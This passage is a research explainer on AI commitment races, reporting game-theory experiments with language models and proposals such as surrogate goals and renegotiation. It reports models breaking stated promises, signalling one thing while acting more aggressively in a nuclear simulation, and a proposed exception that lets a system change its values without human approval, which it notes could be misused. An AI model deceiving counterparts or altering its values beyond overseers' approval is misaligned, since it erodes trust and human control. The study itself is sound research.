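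Researchers have only begun to test whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the team has posted a brief report on its first tests, and very limited capacity is slowing the work. A guide by DiGiovanni (2026), *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, covers the initial workflow, the next steps, and a rough account of which failures count as unambiguous. Nearly all the other evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

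### Chicken, ultimatums and promises

The largest of these experiments suggests that models are cautious. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including Chicken, a higher-stakes version of Chicken, and the ultimatum game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see what had happened in earlier rounds. An index of risk-taking, based on the two Chicken games and two games about signalling, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models.

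The models also bargained moderately. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, where people offer about 40 percent on average. In the Nash demand game, two players each name the share they want, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. When the models played each other, their average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 percent, so typical demands would rarely conflict.

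These results are somewhat reassuring, but the games only let a model choose moves, not bind itself to one in advance. A model that rarely dares might still bind itself to daring if that looked like a safe way to win. Caution is also a disadvantage if others know about it, because they gain by daring against a model that rarely does. A population of models that nearly always swerve is therefore an attractive target for the first one that learns to commit.

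Affonso also found that willingness to cooperate varied widely between models. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent. Cooperation rates also changed between generations. Among OpenAI's small models they fell from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 percent, while among Google's they rose from 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8 percent (Gemini 3 Flash). A disposition, good or bad, may thus disappear from one model to the next without anyone having tried to remove it.

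Some models retaliated in a way that resembles the harsh punishments Kokotajlo worries about. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated, and 0.3 percent of the time after its opponent defected. Affonso thinks this is consistent with a grim trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 was a little more forgiving, cooperating 92.8 and 4.5 percent of the time in the same situations. The estimates for the most advanced models are rough because each model played each opponent only once per game, and the opponents were fixed strategies.

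Prompts can probably change such behaviour. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), researchers gave six models particular beliefs, ran 2,700 simulated ultimatum games with them, and compared the splits with those expected of people with the same beliefs. This is much stronger evidence of how a model bargains under instructions than of how it would bargain without them.

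AI models often break their stated commitments. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measures how often GPT, Claude and Llama models did so over ten rounds of several group games. In the diner's dilemma, friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. The GPT model broke its commitments in this game 97 percent of the time on average, and the Llama model 98 percent. The Claude model averaged 27 percent, with a rate of 100 percent in the first round and 6 percent in the second. In a public goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot, the GPT model's rate fell from 97 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the last. The rate may have fallen because the model became more honest, or because it started promising only what it already intended to do.

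Announcing a commitment therefore does little to bind a model. A rival that understood this would ignore a bare announcement such as "I will never accept less than 60 percent". To gain from committing early, the model would need one of the devices in the table.

Models make good use of binding agreements when someone offers them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models consistently defected when they played once with no extra arrangements. Of the arrangements the researchers added to encourage cooperation, contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, according to a plan that everyone can see in advance.

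Suppose two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

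The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, which suggests that they understood what the agreements were for. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, cooperation increased further. This supports the hope that better ways to commit will lead to better deals. But both players had to agree to a contract, so no model could use one to commit itself alone and present the other with an ultimatum.

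### A simulated nuclear crisis

The models were far less cautious in a simulation of nuclear conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. (This is Project Kahn, which the Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to use.) They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

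Schelling's ideas came up often in the models' written reasoning. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 percent of its games, Gemini in 71 percent and GPT-5.2 in 62 percent. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, which made it seem reliable. At the middle levels of escalation, its actions were more aggressive than its signals 70 percent of the time. Gemini sometimes cultivated a reputation for being unpredictable.

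In every game, the models avoided all eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. In one game, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would learn that sustained pressure works.

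Threats rarely succeeded. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. If models really are this stubborn, committing first would gain them little, so they would have less reason to race to commit. But two stubborn agents that had both committed would clash more often.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four of those it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in every game. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war. The change surprised opponents that had learned to expect restraint.

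The deadline meant that a losing position would soon become a final defeat, so GPT-5.2 had less to lose by escalating. It didn't give the model less time to think, so the escalation isn't evidence of haste. This fits DiGiovanni's expectation that agents will make extreme demands mainly when they have little to lose. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details.

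The simulation has other limits as evidence about commitment. Leaders could go back on any signal on the next turn, so none of them was bound. The scenarios also encouraged toughness, since some made it clear that a leader who backed down could lose allies, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. The models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story. The percentages for each model are also imprecise, because the three models played only 21 games in total. Still, it would be worrying to give a way to bind itself to a system that reasons fluently about credibility and never concedes anything.

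### Answers to Newcomb's problem

Researchers have studied models' views on decision theory more systematically than the models' behaviour. DTBench, from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test understanding. Random guessing would score 40 percent on these. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't count towards the score. Kimi's drift appeared in its answers to some of these attitude questions.

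*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts a December 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that models that understood decision theory better, or did better on general measures of ability, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The essay then reports tests of models from early 2026, which took one box and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion case. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) CDT and plain EDT each recommend only one of these choices, while functional decision theory recommends both.

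The link with ability fits the capability-like account. Anyone who thinks two-boxing is correct will instead see more capable models converging on the same mistake. The link could also come from training data, since functional decision theory has many enthusiasts online and more capable models may have absorbed more of their writing.

A more basic limitation for commitment races is that these answers show which theory a model professes when nothing is at stake. A model could give the answers of functional decision theory in a quiz and still bargain coercively. The questions also don't include a rival, a deadline or an irreversible step, which would make an agent hurry.

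The version of Chicken with levers that lock the steering would make a simple test with all three. A researcher could offer each model the chance to find out how often its opponent pulls the lever, and vary the risk that the opponent locks its steering in the meantime. For a driver with the doubts described earlier, it is better to find out first if that risk is below about 30 percent. A model that pulled its lever immediately when the risk was 5 percent would be committing too early even by its own estimates.

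## Can agents limit the damage that early commitments do?

Some proposals aim to reduce the harm from premature commitments, which they assume agents will make. A compulsory delay would let agents withdraw a commitment before it binds them. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) would leave their demands unchanged but make a clash between those demands less destructive. Neither corrects a flawed decision theory, but a delay gives an agent time to reconsider, and an agent that survives a clash can still learn from it.

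### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang is meant for agents that make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. The system records when each agent publishes a commitment and enforces three rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. It submits the decision in a sealed form and opens it when the period is over.
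3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision, but only if the other agent's period ends sooner.

It is as if a driver threw her steering wheel out of the window and had one chance to catch it when it flew back.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a one-minute period. A driver gets 10 for winning, −20 for swerving and −100 for a crash. Alice commits to daring one second into the game, and Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same a second later. Ordinarily they would now be certain to crash. Under Boomerang they have most of a minute to notice that their commitments conflict. Alice submits a decision to keep her commitment. Bob's period ends after hers, so he can submit a decision to withdraw his if she keeps hers. When they open the decisions, Alice has to dare and Bob is free to swerve.

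Bob could instead dare whatever Alice does and hope that she loses her nerve, but he has little reason to:

| Bob's decision | If Alice keeps her commitment | If Alice withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdraw if Alice keeps hers** | −20 | +10 |
| **Dare regardless** | −100 | +10 |

The protocol's designer also expects agents to come to regard this as the normal way to behave, with the later driver giving way.

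The delay creates a new race at the deadline. If Bob could finalise his decision early and prove it to Alice, she would have to withdraw. She has the same reason to prove hers to him, so both would hurry again, a minute later. The designer therefore makes early proof impossible. Each agent submits a hash of its decision, which is a string of characters that others can later check against the decision but can't turn back into it. The agent mixes in some random characters so that a rival can't hash every likely decision and compare. Anyone who shows before the deadline that they know an agent's decision may cancel that agent's commitment, so if Bob shows Alice his, she will cancel it. Submitting very quickly might also hint at determination, so nobody may submit until part of the period has passed. With these rules, agents can race only to publish first.

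The designer admits that the seal has a weakness. Bob could announce that he will dare regardless and pay a reliable middleman to submit that decision for him. If the middleman keeps the random characters secret, Alice can't prove that she knows the decision, but she has good reason to believe that Bob will dare. Bob might also dare regardless to build a ruthless reputation that will help him in later games. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but honest agents would lose their good reputations too.

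A more basic weakness is that the protocol relies on clock time. If Alice can read Bob's code, she may be able to predict his decision without unsealing it. Bob then gains by being an agent that dares regardless, and the race returns in Kokotajlo's original form, which depends on who learns about whom.

Alice and Bob reach a safe result but not a very good one, because they fixed it in the first two seconds. Bob might later think of a better deal, in which both stop, he publicly admits that she is the braver driver, and he pays her 1. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20. But Alice would have to withdraw before Bob was bound to his side of the deal, and he could then drive on. A fourth rule therefore lets Bob invite her to make her decision depend on his new commitment, even though his period ends later. She can refuse, which keeps her in the stronger position.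 She might also refuse in the hope of a better offer, and the last few seconds could turn into an ultimatum game. The designer would set a cut-off for new offers and a short wait before anyone could refuse one, so that both sides know which offer is the last.

Boomerang would help the two AI systems whose successors each demand 60 percent, because each would see the other's demand before its own became final. But it can only delay commitments made through the shared system, and an AI system can rewrite its own code without using it. The designer regards this as the hardest part of the proposal, and suggests signing up a few of the most important agents early, before any of them has an advantage to protect. Members could also penalise commitments made elsewhere. This is practical for a smart contract, which everyone can see, but much less so for a private change to a system's weights.

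### Keeping the demands, changing the clash

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Agents don't have to withdraw any commitments to make one. The usual method is to make conflict less harmful while everyone keeps bargaining as though it were as harmful as before.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert full of oil. Each parliament trusts a commission of experts to decide whether to invade. The commissions face these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

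| | Bobbesia invades | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland invades** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home and, if they want the desert, send only their leaders to claim it. If both leaders claim it, they do no harm, and each country gets 1. Neither commission would choose this by itself, since if only one country sends its army, that country gets 5 and the other gets −5.

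The parliaments can agree to forbid armies. They tell the commissions to choose between sending a leader and yielding, and to treat a clash between leaders as though it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, two leaders argue in a desert instead, and each country actually gets 1 rather than −3. Each parliament makes its instruction depend on the other's, because otherwise one could keep its army and get the payoff of 5.

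Nobody has to predict what the commissions will do. If each would have invaded a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If they would never have gone to war, the countries lose nothing. But the argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

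The countries may be unable to agree on a simpler deal, such as tossing a coin for the desert. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why agents may be unable to agree on any particular outcome. If each side expects the other to back down, neither thinks a coin toss is an improvement, and even a side that expects to lose has a reason to pretend otherwise. An SPI avoids this problem because each side can keep its own beliefs about who would have won.

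In symbols, let *p* be the strategies that the agents would otherwise have used, one for each agent, and let U*ᵢ*(*p*) be how well agent *i* does when they use them. An SPI is a function *f* that turns *p* into new strategies *f*(*p*) such that

U*ᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ U*ᵢ*(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p*,

and at least one agent does strictly better for at least one *p*. The words "every *p*" are what make the improvement safe. For the two countries, *p* covers every way in which the commissions might have played the game.

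The desert case was convenient because it offered a harmless substitute for war, which plain Chicken lacks. In a version where winning is worth 5, losing 1, both swerving 3 each and crashing −9 each, every outcome except the crash adds up to 6, so the drivers have no surplus with which to soften their losses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way round this using an outsider. The drivers play Chicken on slips of paper, having promised that both will really swerve whatever they write. They then move money around so that each ends up with the payoff the slips would have given them. If both write "dare", each has to end up at −9, so together they pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security, which they sell beforehand. A buyer who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds, which the drivers share. A clash still hurts the drivers as much as a crash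 would, but the buyer now receives the value that a crash would have destroyed. This assumes that the drivers can turn all their gains and losses into payments, which would rarely be true of a war.

### Surrogate goals

A different kind of substitute, called a surrogate goal, could help with threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests that an agent add a meaningless goal to those it already has, in the hope that others will threaten this goal instead. A standard example is a strong wish that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year.

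Suppose system B threatens to wreck system A's power stations unless A pays $100 million. Carrying out the threat would cost A $250 million and B $50 million, and A gives in 70 percent of the time. Now suppose A builds a successor that hates the idea of anyone making a particular sphere, which would cost B $45 million to make. The successor also gives in 70 percent of the time when threatened with the sphere.

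| | B threatens the power stations | B threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| **B gains on average** | $55 million | $56.5 million |
| **A loses on average** | $145 million | $70 million |

B would rather threaten to create the platinum sphere because that threat takes fewer resources to carry out. A gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, B makes a large ball of platinum and all of A's power stations stay intact.

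The successor has to give in at the same rate as before. If it cared too little about the sphere, B would go back to threatening the power stations, and if it cared too much, it would attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that it should respond to a threat against the sphere as it would to a slightly more expensive threat against its original goals. This small discount compensates B for the risk that the successor doesn't really care about the sphere.

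A must also know how B values its options. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, names private information as a major obstacle, since one side will usually be unsure how attractive each threat is. If B can secretly wreck the power stations for $20 million, it gains $64 million on average by threatening them, so it has no incentive to threaten the sphere instead.

### Renegotiation

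Agents can also write the improvement into their commitments by using a renegotiation program, which is a commitment with an added clause. If both sides have this clause and their demands clash, each proposes a less destructive way to end the conflict, and they adopt that proposal if the two match.

The Center's example concerns two agents, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a powerful successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. Before either has thought about SPIs, A is inclined to demand a 50 percent share of the successor's values, and B to demand 80 percent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Together they want 130 percent, so the device goes off. Adding the clause changes only what happens after the clash:

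| | Original commitments | With the clause on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | 50% | 50% |
| **B demands** | 80% | 80% |
| **After the clash** | B sets off the doomsday device | Both try to take over, and nobody sets off the device |

The agents still disagree about what is fair, and a struggle for control is still a bad result, but it is better for both than the end of everything. Neither agent had to lower its demand to get it. If B had no clause, A's program would do the same thing it would have done before.

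The agents could also replace the struggle itself with a lottery. If A would have won the struggle 40 percent of the time, the lottery would give A a 40 percent chance of getting its way. In a more elaborate version, which the Center calls simulated conflict, both sides honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. People have occasionally settled battles in a similar way, through single combat.

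### Would each agent want to take part?

An arrangement that is better for every agent can still fail because each is afraid to propose it. An agent may worry that rivals will push it harder if it shows it is willing to make a conflict less damaging. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part out of self-interest.

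They assume that each player writes a program that will act for it and that can read the other player's program before choosing. Each player picks the program that looks best given its own beliefs about the other, and these beliefs may be badly wrong, so clashes do happen. The result depends mainly on these conditions:

- The players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can influence the other by going first.
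- Each program can read the other exactly, including how it would have responded to different programs.
- Both players know what every outcome is worth to each of them.
- Each player is certain that the other won't punish it merely for being willing to renegotiate.

Given these conditions, A can compare its original program with the same program plus a renegotiation clause. If B has no matching clause, the two versions get the same result, because B treats them alike. If B has one, the version with the clause does at least as well, since it only ever replaces an outcome with something better for both. The clause therefore never costs A anything. (DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player who is otherwise indifferent will include it.)

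The condition about punishment is the least obvious. The argument for it is that A's clause doesn't change how A treats a B without one, so that B has no reason to respond to it. If B does have a clause, A can refuse to renegotiate with programs that bargain harder against agents like A, and B would then lose the benefit it sought by bargaining harder.

The agents may also fail to make matching proposals. After the clash over the successor's values, A might propose an even split and B a split of 80 to 20. Either split would be far better for both agents than the doomsday device, but the device goes off because the proposals don't match.

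DiGiovanni and colleagues propose limiting the damage by having each player offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Suppose each assistant, after a clash, will accept any slot that gives the other employer exactly 1. The first assistant's set contains slots one and three, and the second's contains slots two and three. Slot three is in both sets, so the employers meet then and each gets 1.

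That is as much as each employer would have got by giving in completely. The offer is safe because it is this low. An assistant that offered more would give its rival a reason to hold out, whereas nobody gains by holding out for what they could get by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, players will choose programs that guarantee them at least this much. In the version of Chicken with the levers, two drivers who had both locked their steering would each lose at most 1 instead of 10. The proof does not guarantee the players anything more than this minimum.

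Real AI systems would meet these conditions only roughly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also notes that the ability to read each other's programs may make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive. Some safe Pareto improvements don't require this ability. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements built from promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching how the game went, such as a promise never to use a particular weapon. But something must still make the agent keep a promise that others can check only afterwards.

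### Cheaper conflict, higher demands

Agents may become more willing to risk conflict if it does less damage, just as people with insurance sometimes take less care. An SPI is safe only for a given set of original strategies, and agents that expect one may choose different strategies to begin with.

The levers that lock the steering show how bad this can get. When a crash cost 10, it made sense to pull a lever only if *q*, the chance that the other driver pulls hers, was below 10 percent. Suppose now that both drivers expect a clash to cost them 1 each, thanks to renegotiation. Pulling the lever is worth

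(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−1) = 1 − 2*q*

and this is more than the −*q* that waiting is worth, unless the other driver is certain to pull hers. Both drivers therefore pull their levers and lose 1 each. Two cautious drivers who were afraid of a real crash would have waited, negotiated and averaged 0. The arrangement made each clash ten times cheaper and still left both of them worse off.

An agent will want some assurance that its rival isn't doing this before it agrees to an SPI. The Center has two candidates for what that assurance should be:

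- **Participation independence:** the agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying the stricter condition, foreknowledge independence. For example, it might demand 60 percent from everyone, whether or not they take part. If it had known that its rival would refuse, though, it might have thought harder about the danger and demanded 50. The Center isn't sure whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The lever example suggests that it often is. A driver who always pulls her lever satisfies participation independence, but she pulls it only because she expects a soft landing. Her rival would also find it hard to detect this, because her finished program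 shows what she demands and not what she would have demanded if she had been more afraid.

The Center also doubts parts of the argument that nobody would punish a willing agent. A rival might not study the details of the agent's program and might respond to a crude signal, such as whether it uses SPIs at all. The 2024 method also offers its fallback to anyone with the right kind of program, however aggressively that program renegotiates, so rivals have little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it.

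Agents may also insist on different improvements, as A and B did when one proposed an even split and the other 80 to 20. Defenders point out that this conflict is often milder than the original one, because any improvement that leaves no joint gains unclaimed removes the worst outcome. But the agents still get the worst outcome if they can't settle on an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make them harder to agree on, because payments allow one side to take a larger share of the gain at the other's expense.

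### Oesterheld's gap

Oesterheld, who helped found the theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), has pointed out a gap in it. An SPI *f* guarantees that *f*(*p*) is at least as good for every agent as *p*, the way the agents would have played by default, whatever *p* is. But this doesn't show that *f*(*p*) beats everything else they could do, and it might be worse for some agent than an entirely different strategy, *p*′.

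In the desert example, if both parliaments were going to let their commissions decide, they would do better to forbid armies first, and on the earlier assumption each would then average 1. But Aliceland could get 2 by publicly ordering its commission to invade no matter what. If Bobbesia's commission was still free to choose, it would see the order and yield, because yielding gets it 0 and fighting gets it −3. Bobbesia could issue the same order, and the two countries would then be back in a commitment race, which an SPI was supposed to make less dangerous.

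One way to close the gap is to look for improvements that work on any strategy, including ultimatums. Renegotiation is an attempt at this, because an agent can attach a renegotiation clause to any commitment. Aliceland could order an invasion and still include a clause for the case where Bobbesia had done the same. But each side must still want the clause, and the reasons for wanting it depend on the assumptions of the 2024 result. Another approach is to split the decision in two, so that an agent adopts its surrogate goal before it considers any other commitment. The improvement then applies to whatever the agent decides next, but only if the agent follows that order.

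### How haste can close off these options

The Center distinguishes two ways that early AI systems or their developers could rule out SPIs by mistake. In *incentive lock-out*, everyone could still adopt an improvement, but someone has undermined the reasons to agree to it. In *implementation lock-out*, an agent can no longer adopt one.

An agent could spoil the incentives that a surrogate goal creates by adopting the goal too late. Suppose system A adopts its aversion to the sphere and then decides what to demand from B. It has good reason to keep its demand moderate, because it would hate to see B carry out a threat. Suppose instead that A fixes its demand first, already planning to give its successor the surrogate goal. It knows that any threats will fall on a sphere it doesn't yet care about, so it might ask for 60 percent instead of 50. B can see that A had this opportunity, so it may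 ignore the sphere and threaten the power stations as before. Adopting the goal afterwards doesn't remove B's suspicion, because A has already fixed its demand.

In a race, a hurried agent is likely to settle its demand first and leave the safeguards for later, because the demand is what gives it an advantage over rivals. A surrogate goal also doesn't protect against a threat that is already binding. If B has committed itself to wrecking the power stations, it doesn't help A to start caring about platinum afterwards.

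Waiting can also be a mistake. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result assumes that agents commit at the same time. The Center suspects, based on unpublished work, that the main argument holds without this assumption. If it doesn't, and an agent that moves second finds it harder to persuade its rival to agree, then waiting too long to adopt an SPI would also rule it out. Advice to delay every commitment could therefore do harm, although commitments to demands and commitments to make conflicts less harmful differ enough that an agent could make one early and delay the other.

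An agent that makes its commitment too rigid can't adopt an improvement later. A successor instructed to demand 60 percent and do nothing else can't renegotiate, even if both sides foresee the clash and want to avoid it. Neither can the builder of a doomsday device that goes off automatically when A refuses, unless the builder left a way to stop it. An agent could also lock itself out just by adopting a strict updateless plan. If it hadn't heard of SPIs when it fixed the plan, learning about them later wouldn't change what it does, whereas an open-minded updateless agent would ask what it should have planned if it had known about them.

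Developers can also take this ability away from an AI system. In the Center's example, they did so by banning the system from changing its values without human approval. The extra goal that the system needed after the war was a surrogate goal, and nobody was left to approve it. The Center proposed an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't check in with humans.

A system that wanted to change its values for worse reasons might misuse the exception by calling the change a surrogate goal or deciding too readily that it couldn't reach anybody. The Center thinks this risk is minimal, and narrow wording would keep it small. Developers could also approve a particular surrogate goal in advance, which would leave the ban intact.

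A ban on changing values needn't rule out every SPI, either. The Center points out that an agent can get the effect of a surrogate goal without broadly changing its preferences, by committing to respond to sphere threats as though it cared about the spheres. Renegotiation doesn't change its values at all. Whether a system under the ban could use these alternatives would depend on how its developers worded the rule and whether the system read a new bargaining policy as a forbidden change. Developers who have never heard of SPIs are unlikely to have worded the rule with them in mind.

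The Center plans to collect scenarios like this and turn them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems, alongside its tests of current models. It also suggests that companies put good material about SPIs into their training data. It would be easier to catch a badly worded ban with a checklist than to slow a race with one, and the Center acknowledges that most of the risk may come from races.
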